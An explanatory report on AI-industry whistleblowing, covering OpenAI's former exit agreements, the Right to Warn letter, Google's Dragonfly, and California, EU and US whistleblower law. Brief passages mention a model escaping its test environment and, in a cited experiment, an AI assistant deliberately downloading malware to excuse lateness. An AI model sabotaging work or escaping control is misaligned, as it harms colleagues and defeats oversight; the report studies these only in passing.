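Until May 2024, OpenAI made it very expensive for former employees to criticise the company. Its equity came in units, which employees generally assumed belonged to them once vested. But in the exit papers that OpenAI (2024) gave one departing employee, the company required a signature on a release within 60 days to keep the vested units. The release listed those units as what the employee would get in return for signing. OpenAI was offering people something they thought they already owned, on these terms:

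- They could not make disparaging statements to anyone in a way reasonably calculated to harm OpenAI's reputation. The clause had no end date.
- They had to keep the terms secret from everyone except their lawyer, tax adviser and immediate family, and were liable if any of those people talked.
- They gave up legal claims against the company, including claims over whistleblowing and retaliation, as far as the law allowed.
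- If they broke the agreement, OpenAI could take back the equity and recover its legal costs.

People who signed the agreement could still give information to a government agency, although they waived any money the agency might recover for them. They could also obey a court order to speak, but had to tell OpenAI's human resources department about it. The agreement therefore let people go to a regulator but made it very risky to talk to a journalist.

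The news site Vox, which obtained the documents, reported that OpenAI gave at least two people seven days to sign. When one former employee refused and found a lawyer, the company told him that he might be excluded from future sales of equity. OpenAI was private, so employees could usually sell their equity only at sales the company organised. Someone excluded from those sales could hold equity worth millions of dollars and be unable to sell it.

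The secrecy clause helps explain why so few outsiders knew about these terms. According to Vox, quoted in Willison (2024), even acknowledging that the agreement existed violated it. People considering a job at OpenAI therefore couldn't learn about it from those who had signed. AIWI traces the practice to 2017, while OpenAI's chief strategy officer said the equity provision dated from 2019.

### Daniel Kokotajlo's refusal

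Kokotajlo resigned from OpenAI in April 2024 after two years there, mostly working on forecasting and governance. He refused to sign the release. On 11 May he wrote on the forum LessWrong that the equity he had given up was about 85% of his family's net worth, according to AIWI's *Right to Warn & Daniel Kokotajlo*. News outlets valued it at $1.7 million to $2 million, which would have left the family with roughly $300,000 to $350,000.

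He wrote that he wanted to remain able to criticise OpenAI in future, though he wasn't yet sure what he would say. He was still bound by the confidentiality agreement he had signed when he joined, so his refusal protected his right to express opinions about the company more than his right to reveal what it was doing.

Vox published its first article on the agreements on 17 May, and OpenAI contacted Kokotajlo within three hours. The next day Altman apologised and said the company had never taken back anyone's vested equity and would not do so. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Releases Former Staffers From Non-Disparagement Clauses* (2024) reported on 23 May that OpenAI was releasing most former employees from their promises not to criticise it, except those to whom it had made the same promise. OpenAI also removed the clause from its standard exit papers.

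Altman said he hadn't known about the equity provision. Vox then published leaked documents signed by him and other executives, Gizmodo reported. Altman's signature was on company papers from April 2023 that gave OpenAI wide powers over former employees' equity. This shows that he had the chance to know about the provision, but he may have signed without reading every clause. Todor Markov, a former OpenAI researcher, later said in a court declaration that Altman had lied to employees about how much he knew of the company's practices, according to Fortune (2025). Markov was by then working for Anthropic, and the declaration was filed in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, so a competitor stood to benefit from it.

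The counterfactual is clearer here than for most of the petitions and resignations. OpenAI had kept the provision for at least five years and dropped it within a week of the Vox article. Its strategy chief said that staff had noticed the problem about a month earlier, so the company might have changed the wording for future leavers anyway. It is much less likely that, without the article, it would have written to hundreds of former employees to release them. The resignations of Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike that week added to the pressure, but they don't explain why OpenAI changed this particular contract.

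Kokotajlo's share of the credit is less certain, because Vox hasn't confirmed that his comments prompted its investigation. Former employees who leaked documents also took a large risk, and the article might have appeared without him. But he could talk openly about the agreement because he hadn't signed it, whereas more than 500 people may have signed, according to a LessWrong post that AIWI cites.

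Unlike a threat to resign, disclosure can give influence to employees with almost no bargaining power inside the company, if they have a document that outsiders can understand. A company can ignore one ordinary engineer who threatens to leave, but a contract is equally good evidence whether a junior engineer or the chief scientist reveals it.

OpenAI also gave up little by making the change, since it said it had never used the power. The change affected what former employees could say, but had no direct effect on how the company tested or released models. Only five people had publicly confirmed their release when AIWI wrote its account, though others may have had no reason to announce theirs. Anthropic changed its contracts too. One of its co-founders said in July 2024 that the company had been removing similar terms from its severance agreements since 1 June and wouldn't enforce the old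 ones. The removals began two weeks after the Vox article, so OpenAI's embarrassment probably contributed.

### The "Right to Warn" letter

On 4 June 2024, Kokotajlo and 12 other people published *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. Eleven of the 13 were current or former OpenAI employees, and the other two came from Google DeepMind. Six signed anonymously, including all four who still worked at OpenAI. The only current employee of either company to give his name was Neel Nanda, a DeepMind researcher who studies what happens inside AI models.

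The signatories warned of dangers ranging from misinformation to human extinction, and said that confidentiality agreements stopped them from telling the public what they knew. They asked AI companies to:

- stop enforcing agreements that prevent criticism
- create an anonymous process for reporting concerns
- support a culture of open criticism
- refrain from retaliating against employees who share confidential information about risks.

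Platformer noted that the letter and the interviews around it contained very little detail. In the New York Times, Kokotajlo's only specific complaint was that some employees believed Microsoft had released a version of GPT-4 in its Bing search engine without proper testing, which Microsoft denied. The signatories said their contracts prevented them from saying more. That may well be true, but readers could not tell an employee withholding strong evidence from one with only a general worry.

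OpenAI replied that it was proud of its safety record and agreed that rigorous debate was crucial. It pointed to its anonymous hotline and a new safety committee, but both existed before the letter, so neither was a result of it. Google didn't comment.

In July, OpenAI whistleblowers complained to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US financial regulator, that the company's agreements illegally discouraged employees from warning regulators. The SEC was a clever choice because it can punish companies for obstructing whistleblowers, even though it can't decide whether a model is too dangerous to release. The exit papers did let people speak to agencies, which weakens the complaint if it depended on those papers alone. But someone who had given up the right to any financial recovery and feared losing her equity might still have stayed silent.

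AIWI found no public record of the SEC acting on the complaint. Five senators wrote to Altman that month asking him to confirm that OpenAI had dropped terms that could penalise employees for raising concerns. AIWI also says the case influenced later whistleblower laws and bills, although it concedes in its announcement of the review that the direct link is unknown. Others were also calling for whistleblower protections. For instance, *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) recommended them as one of several ways to make a secretive industry more transparent.

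### Jack Poulson and the censored search engine

Poulson's resignation from Google in 2018 shows how hard it is to separate one person's effect from everyone else's. He was a senior research scientist who worked on search. On 1 August that year, The Intercept published leaked details of Project Dragonfly, Google's censored search engine for China. Only a few hundred of Google's 88,000 employees had known about the project, and Poulson wasn't one of them.

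In an essay for The Intercept (2018), Poulson described spending a month asking his managers for an explanation. Colleagues searching Google's source code found a blacklist that included the phrase "human rights", and code that linked searches to users' phone numbers. When a company meeting ended without a substantive answer, he gave two weeks' notice in a six-page letter that most employees could read. Before he left, he met Jeff Dean, who argued that Google would censor only a small number of searches.

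Some colleagues told him to stay until Google had made a final decision. He told The Intercept (2018) that by then he would have no chance of changing it, "whereas if I resign beforehand, then there's some chance of impact". He believed about five people had resigned over the project. More than 1,400 employees signed a letter demanding more transparency and an ombudsman to assess the ethical issues.

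Poulson had not planned to speak to the press, but he changed his mind after the chair of Google's parent company remarked that some form of censorship existed almost everywhere. In September he went public and wrote to a Senate committee two days before Google's chief privacy officer was due to testify. Senator Ted Cruz pressed the officer on Dragonfly and got evasive answers. Some weeks later, Vice President Mike Pence called on Google to end the project.

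By December Dragonfly had almost stopped, but apparently for another reason. Engineers had been studying real searches from 265.com, a Chinese web directory that Google owned, to work out what to censor. Google's rules required its privacy team to review such analysis, but the team learned of it only from The Intercept's reporting, and then confronted the executives in charge. The Intercept's *Google’s Secret China Project “Effectively Ended” After Internal Confrontation* (2018) reports, citing two sources, that Google then stopped engineers from using the data. They had to study searches by Chinese speakers in countries such as Malaysia and the United States instead, and those searches were too different from searches in China to give accurate results. Google moved several groups of engineers to other projects.

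On this account, two groups of insiders were mainly responsible for the outcome. The people who leaked the project revealed the evidence, and the privacy team had the authority to act on it. The leak mattered mainly because the privacy team learned from it something that others in the company had kept from them.

Poulson's campaign probably had a smaller effect. His letter gave senators material for their questions and made it harder for Google to restart Dragonfly quietly. But many others were pressing the company in the same months. *Google China Censored Search Coverage* (Gallagher, 2018) lists dated articles on a leaked transcript of a private meeting, worldwide protests by Amnesty International, a second staff letter and a hostile congressional hearing for the chief executive. Google would probably have shelved the project even if Poulson had stayed in his job.

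Google told the Senate in July 2019 that it had terminated Dragonfly, but did not rule out building a censored search engine for China in the future. AIWI's *Jack Poulson* lists the termination as an outcome of his case, but notes that he wasn't solely responsible. The people who first leaked Dragonfly probably had more influence, but they aren't among AIWI's named whistleblowers.

### What 22 cases can and can't prove

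In March 2026 AIWI published a review of disclosures by insiders at AI and technology companies. AIWI had identified more than 70 cases and published 22, 16 with anonymous sources and six with named whistleblowers. According to AIWI, all six cases with named whistleblowers resulted in "company impact".

| Person | Company | Concern | What AIWI records as following |
|---|---|---|---|
| Daniel Kokotajlo | OpenAI | Suppressed warnings about AI | New exit terms, influence on legislation |
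| Timnit Gebru | Google | Suppressed research on language models | Changes to Google's AI ethics work |
| Jack Poulson | Google | Censored search engine | End of the project |
| Frances Haugen | Facebook | Harm from social media algorithms | Influence on EU and UK law |
| Shane Jones | Microsoft | Violent and sexual images from an AI tool | Updated safety features |
| Lukasz Krupski | Tesla | Safety of the driver-assistance system | Recall of two million vehicles |

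AIWI counts greater public or regulatory scrutiny as impact, and almost anyone who becomes known as a whistleblower will have brought some scrutiny on the company, so its findings don't show a 100% success rate. For Haugen, AIWI lists scrutiny and new laws, but no particular change that Facebook made.

As with petitions, people hear more about disclosures that worked. Suppose 200 employees disclose a problem and the company changes something in 20 of those cases. If half of the successful cases become well known but only 2% of the others do, there will be about 14 well-known cases, 10 of them successful. The success rate among well-known cases will then be more than 70%, although the true rate is 10%. AIWI then chose its cases from the ones it could find.

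Three of the six cases concerned a car, a social network and a search engine, so they provide little evidence of how a frontier developer would respond to a warning about a powerful model. When someone reports a defect in a car, a regulator can require a recall, but no long-established agency has the same power over an AI model that behaves badly in tests.

The anonymous cases are more recent and closer to the subject. AIWI selected them from 30 cases it tracked between March 2025 and February 2026. Its summary attributes six to OpenAI and five to xAI, but its list contains seven about OpenAI, six about xAI, two about Meta and one about Anthropic. Not all are whistleblowing in the usual sense. One is about subpoenas that OpenAI sent to nonprofit groups, whose leaders described the subpoenas under their own names.

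Some of AIWI's claims about what these disclosures achieved are doubtful. It lists a French police raid on xAI's offices as a consequence of anonymous reporting, because the raid came days after former employees described the company's weak safeguards to the Washington Post. Police usually need longer than that to prepare a raid, so they had probably planned it already. AIWI reports that the disclosures about OpenAI's shorter safety tests renewed debate and prompted questions from Congress, but it doesn't report that OpenAI gave its testers more time. The best evidence of influence comes from Meta, which removed its rules permitting romantic chats with minors after a reporter asked about them.

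To measure how often disclosures succeed, researchers would need a list of cases compiled before anyone knew the outcomes. A lawyers' network or a whistleblower charity could record each case when the employee first asks for help, then check a year later whether the company has changed what the employee complained about. Comparing those cases with similar problems that nobody disclosed would give a rough idea of how many changes would have happened anyway.

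### What it costs to speak

The six named whistleblowers had very different experiences afterwards. Krupski reported surveillance and sanctions at Tesla and won two legal cases, but AIWI says he received only about £10,000 in compensation and remains unemployed. Jones still works for Microsoft. Three of the six founded organisations. Poulson's researches technology companies' military and government contracts, and he runs it as a volunteer. He recalls being told when he left Google that the company could forgive his politics unless he did something unforgivable, "like speaking to the press".

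The people who signed the "Right to Warn" letter under their own names have mostly done well. Two of the former OpenAI researchers now work at Anthropic, and Nanda still leads a team at DeepMind. But they had rare skills and could find other work, which is probably one reason they felt able to sign. An annotator on a temporary contract, or an engineer whose visa depends on her job, shouldn't expect the same result.

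These cases can't show how often companies retaliate. Cases that involve retaliation are more likely to become public, but people who expect it may never speak, so the known cases could overstate or understate the risk. Interviews with other kinds of protesters do show that the fear of retaliation is reasonable. *Weaving Privacy and Power* (Kapoor, Sun and colleagues, 2022) draws on interviews with 29 people who had organised collective action at American technology workplaces. Employer retaliation was one of the risks they experienced most often, along with conflict between workers, burnout and leaks to management.

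Whistleblowers tend to bear the risk alone, as Kapoor and colleagues point out, while organisers can spread it across a group. They mention Susan Fowler, who wrote publicly about harassment at Uber and later reported that private investigators hired by its executives had followed her.

People who help whistleblowers or criticise a company from outside can face pressure too. In 2025, while Elon Musk was suing OpenAI, the company subpoenaed more than seven nonprofit groups for information on their funding, any dealings with Musk, and their discussions of a Californian AI bill. One of the groups lost its insurance cover, according to AIWI. OpenAI was entitled to seek evidence for a lawsuit, but demands that broad could make other groups reluctant to help its employees. A senior OpenAI employee publicly criticised the subpoenas.

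### Tracing leaks

Speaking anonymously reduces the personal risk only if the company can't work out who spoke. According to a February 2026 report in The Information, summarised by AIWI, OpenAI's security team built a special version of ChatGPT for investigating leaks, with access to the company's internal Slack messages, emails and documents. Staff gave the tool a news article, and it searched for matching internal text and for the people who had access to that text. The report came from a single unnamed source, so the details are uncertain.

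A search like this could narrow the suspects quickly. If an article draws on a document that 400 people could open, the source is hard to identify. If it also draws on a second document, and only 12 people could open both, the company has a short list. But access doesn't prove that any of the 12 was the source. One of them may have described the documents to a colleague who then leaked them, and the company might question or dismiss someone innocent.

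Companies traced leaks before they had chatbots to help. In 2018, after an engineer on Dragonfly wrote a memo about the project, Google's human resources department reportedly ordered employees who had opened it to delete their copies. The department's emails contained hidden trackers that showed when someone had read them. The organisers Kapoor and colleagues interviewed protected themselves from management by using devices and accounts their employer didn't own, and by limiting who could see their plans. These precautions protect conversations between colleagues, but they don't help much when a journalist publishes wording that only a few people have seen.

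### The company's case for secrecy

AI companies have good reasons to keep some things confidential. A competitor or a foreign government could copy a training method from a leaked document. A description of how a model got past its safeguards might help someone repeat the attack. Customers expect the company to keep their data private. A leak can also mislead, because an alarming test result may have an innocent explanation that the employee never saw. And an employee who leaks alone makes a decision that affects everyone at the company without anyone having checked whether she is right about the danger.

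Secrecy also helps people be candid. A tester is more likely to write down an embarrassing result if she expects only her colleagues to read it. Someone who values internal objections has a reason to oppose indiscriminate leaks, since managers who fear leaks may stop putting their doubts in writing.

These reasons support protecting particular secrets but not banning criticism, because a former employee can call a company reckless without revealing how it trains its models. They also don't justify a definition of secrets as broad as the one in OpenAI's exit papers, which covered the company's staffing, practices and even "philosophies". Under that wording, a researcher who said publicly that her safety team had shrunk from ten people to three could have broken her agreement.

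A narrower confidentiality rule would keep model designs, security weaknesses and customers' data secret, but let employees give a regulator any facts it needs to judge a danger. The public would learn less than it does from a leak to a newspaper, and the rule would work only if the regulator had the expertise and power to act. If it lacked either, a worried employee would still have a strong reason to call a journalist.

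Leaks can also make later problems harder for staff to find. After someone leaked executives' remarks at a meeting about Dragonfly, Google stopped remote employees from watching such meetings on their own computers and closed off documents about the project. Poulson's colleagues had found the blacklist only because most of Google's engineers could search its source code. Restricting access after a leak may reduce further leaks, but it also leaves fewer employees able to notice a similar project.

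## Legal protection and company reporting rules

A protected disclosure is a report that an employer may not legally punish someone for making. In most US states, employees get this protection only when they report a breach of the law, such as fraud. Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026), in *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*, name New York as an exception. A company that releases a dangerous AI model after too little testing may have broken no law. The federal Whistleblower Protection Act covers warnings of a "substantial and specific" danger, but it protects only government employees.

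They give the attack on Hugging Face as an example. Suppose an OpenAI employee had realised beforehand that a model might break out of its test environment and had told a government agency. It is unclear whether any law would have stopped OpenAI from firing her.

An employee with legal protection may still struggle to prove why she lost her job. According to Sayidali and colleagues, OpenAI fired a senior safety executive in January 2026, weeks after she objected to a product launch and raised concerns about child safety. The company said that she had discriminated against a male employee, which she denies, and that her firing was unrelated to her objections. Outsiders can't tell which account is right. If a court can't either, the result may depend on which side has to prove its account.

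### Rules in California, the EU and Congress

California and the EU have rules that partly fill the gap, and a bill in the US Congress would go further. The table shows the status of each in late 2026.

| | California's SB 53 | EU Whistleblower Directive and AI Act | US AI Whistleblower Protection Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who has protection | Employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents | Current, former and prospective workers, contractors, shareholders and directors | Current and former employees and independent contractors |
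| What they may report | A specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or a breach of the law's transparency rules | Breaches of the AI Act, including conduct that defeats its purpose | Breaches of federal law, failure to respond to a substantial and specific danger, and security lapses that could let someone steal advanced AI |
| Whom they may tell | The state attorney general, federal authorities, managers, and covered colleagues who can investigate | An internal channel, public authorities and, under certain conditions, the public | Regulators, law enforcement, Congress, managers, and colleagues who can act |
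| Remedies | Court orders, legal fees and whatever other state laws provide | National law sets them, and courts presume that the employer retaliated | Reinstatement, double back pay and damages |
| Status | In force since January 2026 | In force for AI Act breaches since August 2026 | Not law, and still pending in November 2026 |

### California's narrow protection

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), known as SB 53, requires developers with annual revenue above $500 million to publish a safety framework and comply with it. With each new frontier model, they must also publish summaries of their tests for catastrophic risks. The law's effective date is 1 January 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Worker protection regulation in Act on frontier artificial intelligence models*.

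SB 53's whistleblower provisions mainly protect risk staff. An engineer who notices something alarming while training models probably doesn't qualify, nor does a contractor. Winshell (2025) reported in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* that late amendments had narrowed eligibility. Other employees can still report a breach of SB 53 under an older state law, but that doesn't help them if the danger they have noticed doesn't break any rule.

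The danger must also be catastrophic, meaning it could contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, a model committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or a model escaping control. A chatbot that harmed thousands of users one at a time wouldn't meet this definition. Lawful activity by the federal government doesn't count either, so the law would not have helped Google employees who feared lawful military uses of their models.

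Sayidali and colleagues criticise this threshold, but an employee can avoid it by reporting a breach of SB 53's other rules. Because developers must comply with their own frameworks, skipping a promised safety test may now be illegal. Employees therefore have a right to report broken promises, although their employer still chooses what to promise. In February 2026, Anthropic narrowed its commitment to pause development, which also reduced what its staff could report as a breach. The law allows such changes if the developer publishes the new framework and a justification within 30 days.

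SB 53 makes it easier for an employee to win a retaliation suit. She has to show that her report probably contributed to her punishment. The company must then produce "clear and convincing" evidence that it would have done the same for legitimate reasons if she had not made the report. Staff influence is hard to measure because it also depends on what a company would have done otherwise, but in these suits the company loses if nobody can establish that. A judge can also issue a temporary order against the company, and must consider whether the retaliation would make other employees afraid to speak up.

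Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel, send monthly updates to anyone who reports a problem, and share reports every quarter with directors and officers, except those accused in them. The quarterly sharing addresses the danger that bad news never reaches the board. Luskin (2025), in *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections*, praised the secure channel and the requirement to tell employees about their rights.

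The penalties for breaking the transparency rules are small for companies of this size. The maximum is $1 million per violation, and only the attorney general can sue to collect it. At its revenue rate in the third quarter of 2026, Anthropic earned that much about every eight minutes. A report to the attorney general is more likely to influence a developer through any investigation and publicity than through a fine.

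### The EU's wider protection

The EU's Whistleblower Directive of 2019 sets minimum protections that each member country writes into its own law. Article 87 of the AI Act applies these protections to people who report breaches of the act. The reference site Longterm Wiki gives August 2026 as the start date.

The directive still requires a breach, but this can include conduct that defeats the purpose of the rules without directly violating them. The AI Act also requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce serious risks. A reckless release that breaks no law in much of the United States may therefore be a breach in France.

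Workers may report through an internal channel or directly to a public authority. Employers with at least 50 workers must set up an internal channel, acknowledge a report within seven days and give feedback within three months. If an employer's action harms a worker who has made a report, the employer has to prove that it acted for another, justified reason.

Unlike SB 53 and the US bill, the directive can also protect people who talk to journalists. A worker can go public if the authorities fail to act in time, or if she reasonably believes the public is in imminent danger. She can also go public if reporting to the authorities would expose her to retaliation or be unlikely to work. American law leaves employees least protected when they give documents to the press, which is the method that worked best against OpenAI's exit agreements.

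The directive doesn't apply in Britain, where Google DeepMind has its headquarters, so employees in London have to rely on British law.

### The bill in Congress

The U.S. Senate's *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* would fill the gap most directly, because workers could report a company's failure to deal with a serious danger without identifying a broken law. It would cover any employer, not only frontier developers, and would stop companies from making workers waive their rights or go to arbitration first. An employee would complain to the Secretary of Labor. If she had no final decision after 180 days, she could take the case to federal court and ask for a jury trial.

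The bill also covers punishment of former employees. This provision would probably have applied if OpenAI had excluded a former employee from a share sale because he had warned a regulator.

The bill's weak point may be that it doesn't mention equity. Suppose a researcher earning $400,000 a year wins her case two years after the company fired her. Double back pay gives her $1.6 million, but if she also lost $5 million in unvested shares, she needs a court to include them in her damages or in another remedy. Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026) points out that the bill doesn't offer rewards, unlike the SEC's programme for reporting securities fraud.

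Senators Chuck Grassley and Chris Coons introduced the bill with four colleagues in May 2025. In June 2026 they proposed nearly identical protections as an amendment to the annual defence bill, which Congress almost always passes. Grassley tried in late September to pass the original bill by unanimous consent, which any one senator can block. It was still pending on 5 November, according to Legal 500. If it doesn't pass before the new Congress begins in January 2027, its supporters will have to reintroduce it.

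*November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reported that Democrats had won both chambers in the November elections. Three Democrats and three Republicans originally sponsored the bill, so the change of majority won't necessarily hurt its chances.

Congress could also weaken California's protections. Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, reported that a House package would replace the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois with federal rules. Anthropic has circulated a draft bill that would protect whistleblowers but override some state laws on risk disclosure, according to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026). If Congress cancelled SB 53's transparency duties but kept its whistleblower provisions, employees would have no breaches of those duties left to report. Whether this left them worse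 off would depend on the federal protections they received.

### What companies promise

OpenAI published its revised Raising Concerns Policy on 12 January 2026. OpenAI (2026) says that employees can raise issues about AI safety, the law or company policies, and that it prohibits retaliation. They can go to their manager, human resources, Compliance or Legal, or use an anonymous Integrity Line that opened in April 2024. OpenAI also acknowledges their right to report to government agencies, including the SEC and California's attorney general.

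OpenAI's Legal and Security teams help handle reports of potential violations. Transformer's *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?* criticised the earlier policy because the legal team that received complaints would also have to defend the company against them. The Security team reportedly built the tool for tracing leaks to journalists, so employees may also doubt that their anonymous reports will stay anonymous. OpenAI sends certain issues to the board's audit committee, so some reports can bypass management.

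Anthropic's policy is more specific about safety. According to AIWI, the company regards internal reports that it has broken its Responsible Scaling Policy as legally protected from retaliation. AIWI wanted to know the legal basis for this and how far the policy covers research partners and others who aren't direct employees. In California, the basis is likely SB 53, which makes breaking the framework unlawful. Elsewhere, the promise may depend on whether a court would treat the policy as binding.

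OpenAI's policy covers more kinds of concern, while Anthropic's is clearer about breaches of its safety framework. Neither is a substitute for a law, because the company that made the promise is also the first to judge whether it has kept it. In *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves*, Koch (2026) argued that OpenAI's firings in the autumn of 2026 exposed the risks of self-policing. Koch founded AIWI and campaigns for stronger protection, so he isn't a neutral observer.

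### The campaign to publish the policies

In July 2025 the AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI) began a campaign asking AI companies to publish their whistleblowing policies and provide evidence that the policies worked. More than 35 people and organisations signed up. Five of the six companies the campaign targeted had not published their policies: Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, xAI and Mistral. AIWI (2025) noted that OpenAI had published its policy only after the scandal over its exit agreements.

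The campaigners argued in *Call on AI Companies* that whistleblowing policies contain procedures and legal guarantees, not trade secrets. The Information reported that one company responded with a cease-and-desist letter, a formal demand to stop that often threatens legal action. The report didn't name the company, and the letter doesn't show that the company would have won in court. Still, sending such a letter to people who ask to see its whistleblowing policy gives a company's own employees a reason to doubt that policy.

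Anthropic published its policy after the campaign began, but four of the six companies still hadn't published theirs. The campaign may have helped, but California had also passed SB 53, which required developers to set up an internal reporting channel and tell employees their rights. OpenAI's revision appeared 11 days after that law took effect. However, SB 53 doesn't require companies to publish their policies, so outside pressure or competition between Anthropic and OpenAI probably contributed to the decision to publish.

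### A test on the wrong version

An evaluator might discover that her company ran a published biological-weapons test on an earlier version of the model than the one it released. Insiders complained of something similar at OpenAI in 2025, and the company replied that the versions were basically identical.

In California, the evaluator is a covered employee because she assesses catastrophic risks. Her company may have published a misleading statement, or failed to summarise a proper assessment of the model it released. The company would have a defence if the difference between the versions was trivial, or if it made the statement reasonably and in good faith. She would be protected even if that defence succeeded, as long as she had reasonable cause to believe that the company broke the law.

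She may tell her manager, a covered colleague with authority to investigate, the attorney general or a federal authority, or use the anonymous channel. If the company fires her for it, she can sue with the burden of proof in her favour. SB 53 doesn't protect her if she calls a journalist. A product engineer who noticed the same problem could report the breach under the older state law, but a contractor probably couldn't use either law.

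The US bill would help her less than California's law would in this case. An outdated test isn't necessarily a danger, so she would have to argue either that the company was ignoring a danger or that it broke federal law by misleading its customers. But the bill would let her take the matter to any member of Congress. If the company is publicly traded and the false statement could mislead investors, she might also have a case for going to the SEC.

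An evaluator in Paris would need a different argument, because the AI Act doesn't generally require developers to publish test results. She could report that the company had failed to evaluate the model it released, or had given regulators the wrong documents. She may tell the company or go straight to a public authority, such as the European Commission's AI Office, which supervises general-purpose models. If the authority takes no appropriate action within three months, or six in justified cases, she can go to the press without losing her legal protection.

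Company policy matters most where no law applies. At OpenAI, the employee could report the test to her manager or the Integrity Line and cite the ban on retaliation, but the company would investigate itself. At Anthropic, she would be in a stronger position if the Responsible Scaling Policy required the test. At a company that keeps its policy secret, a job applicant can't find out what would happen to someone who reported such a problem.

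### Trade secrets, security and false alarms

The Information reported that AI developers, including OpenAI and Anthropic, have opposed whistleblower protection bills, arguing that employees might reveal trade secrets. The California Legislature responded mainly by limiting who may receive a report. It also exempted the reports from public records requests and told officials to weigh trade secrets before passing the reports on. The EU directive makes it lawful for a worker to disclose a trade secret if they meet the directive's other conditions.

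The US bill has no provision on trade secrets. A separate federal law lets people reveal them to officials in confidence, but only to report a suspected breach of the law. An employee who warns of a danger that breaks no law might therefore be protected from dismissal but still be sued over the trade secrets in her report. Congress could fix this by extending the federal law's immunity to reports of the dangers the bill covers.

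Security is a better reason for caution than trade secrets. California's officials must consider cybersecurity and national security before sharing a report. The EU directive leaves classified information to national rules. Whistleblowing is partly a security measure under the US bill, which protects people who report that someone could steal an advanced model. But the bill doesn't restrict what members of Congress do with the information, and a careless office could leak it.

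All three texts protect an employee who makes a reasonable mistake. Under the EU directive, countries must also penalise people who knowingly report false information. The US bill and SB 53 require a reasonable belief, although good faith is enough for SB 53's internal channel. Some reports will still be wrong. Suppose employees make 50 reports a year, only five of them correct, and each takes one investigator two weeks to check. Checking them all would take about two years of one person's time and find five real problems, which is worthwhile if any of them concerns a dangerous model. A mistaken report that delays a release would cost the company far more, but the employee can't order a delay, and managers or officials can examine the evidence first.

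These objections justify careful limits on who receives sensitive information, but they are no reason to protect only risk staff, because an engineer's report to the attorney general is no more likely to leak than an evaluator's.

### Evidence that employees use these protections

There is very little public evidence on whether companies' reporting policies work. When the campaign began in 2025, no major AI company published figures on how many reports it received or what happened to them, according to *Call on AI Companies*. AIWI's company ratings measure only whether the policies are public.

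Beginning in January 2027, California's attorney general must publish anonymised annual totals of employee reports, which will exclude concerns raised only inside a company. A low total could mean that developers behaved well or fixed problems internally, but it could also mean that employees were afraid to report or that few of them qualified. Companies could make the total easier to interpret by publishing how many internal reports they received, how many led to a change, and how many employees who reported under their own names still worked there a year later.

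## How people judge a technology after a few bad acts

When a disclosure or an accident exposes misconduct at an AI developer, people may think worse of the employee responsible, the company, its competitors or AI as a whole. Psychologists call it spillover when one member's act changes people's attitude to the whole group. Spillover from one AI system to others appears clearly in experiments, but much less clearly in polls taken before and after real incidents.

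### Why trust falls faster than it rises

*Perceived risk, trust, and democracy* (Slovic, 1993) is the classic account of how people lose trust in those who manage a dangerous technology. Its asymmetry principle is that trust is much easier to destroy than to create. The evidence came from a survey, archived as *Role of Trust in Risk Perception and Risk Management, April 1992* (1998), in which respondents read 45 hypothetical news events about a fictitious nuclear power plant. They said how much each event, considered on its own, would raise or lower their trust in the plant's managers. Bad news changed their trust much more than good news did.

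The respondents were college students, according to *The Mechanism of Trust in Risk perception* (2013), a later review. A bigger problem is that the result depends on which events are on the list. It's hard to think of any good news about a power plant that is as good as a serious accident is bad, so a list could produce the asymmetry even if people gave equally important news equal weight. But the same imbalance exists outside the survey, where accidents make the news far more often than years of safe operation.

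Poortinga and Pidgeon (2004), in *Trust, the Asymmetry Principle, and the Role of Prior Beliefs*, found the same pattern when they asked 396 people in Britain about genetically modified (GM) food. They also considered whether existing opinions might explain it, since people who already oppose GM food may dismiss good news. Cvetkovich, Siegrist and colleagues (2002), in *New Information and Social Trust*, found in two surveys that people's initial trust mattered, as did whether the news was good or bad. A scandal at an AI company may therefore change few minds among people who already distrust the industry.

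### Does one AI's wrongdoing count against all AIs?

*The AI Double Standard* (Manoli, Pauketat and Anthis, 2024) reports two online experiments with American participants, 720 in the first and 684 in the second. Everyone read about an assistant in an office with an important deadline. In one version, the assistant deliberately downloaded malicious software to use the damage as an excuse for falling behind, and the download disrupted colleagues' work. In the other, it downloaded ordinary software by the standard procedure. Some participants read that the assistant was human, and others that it was an AI.

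Participants then rated how likely the assistant, and the group it belonged to, would be to do immoral things, on a scale from 1 to 7. In the first experiment, the groups were chatbot assistants and human assistants. In the second, the assistant was named Ezal, and the groups were AIs and humans in general. The table shows the average ratings of each group.

| Group rated | After the ordinary act | After the sabotage | Difference |
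|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot assistants (first experiment) | 2.74 | 3.93 | 1.19 |
| Human assistants (first experiment) | 2.67 | 3.49 | 0.82 |
| AIs in general (second experiment) | 2.51 | 3.61 | 1.10 |
| Humans in general (second experiment) | 4.05 | 4.15 | 0.10 |

Sabotage by one assistant, Ezal, lowered people's opinion of other AIs. Ratings of AIs in general differed by 1.10, which is about 0.8 standard deviations and about 40% of the difference in ratings of Ezal itself.

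The evidence that people judge AIs by a harsher standard than humans is weaker. In the first experiment, the sabotage hurt the reputation of human assistants too, and the gap between them and the chatbots could have been due to chance. The double standard appeared only in the second experiment, which compared AIs in general with all of humanity. Participants had met thousands of people, so a story about one more should hardly have affected their opinion of humanity. Manoli and colleagues suggest that people see AIs as much more alike than humans are. But they changed three things between the experiments (the name, the breadth of the groups, and asking everyone about both groups), so they can't tell which change removed the spillover for humans.

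Even after reading about the sabotage, participants thought AIs in general were less likely than humans to act immorally. In a spring 2026 survey of 1,099 American adults, however, YouGov (2026) found that 64% had little or no trust in AI to make ethical decisions.

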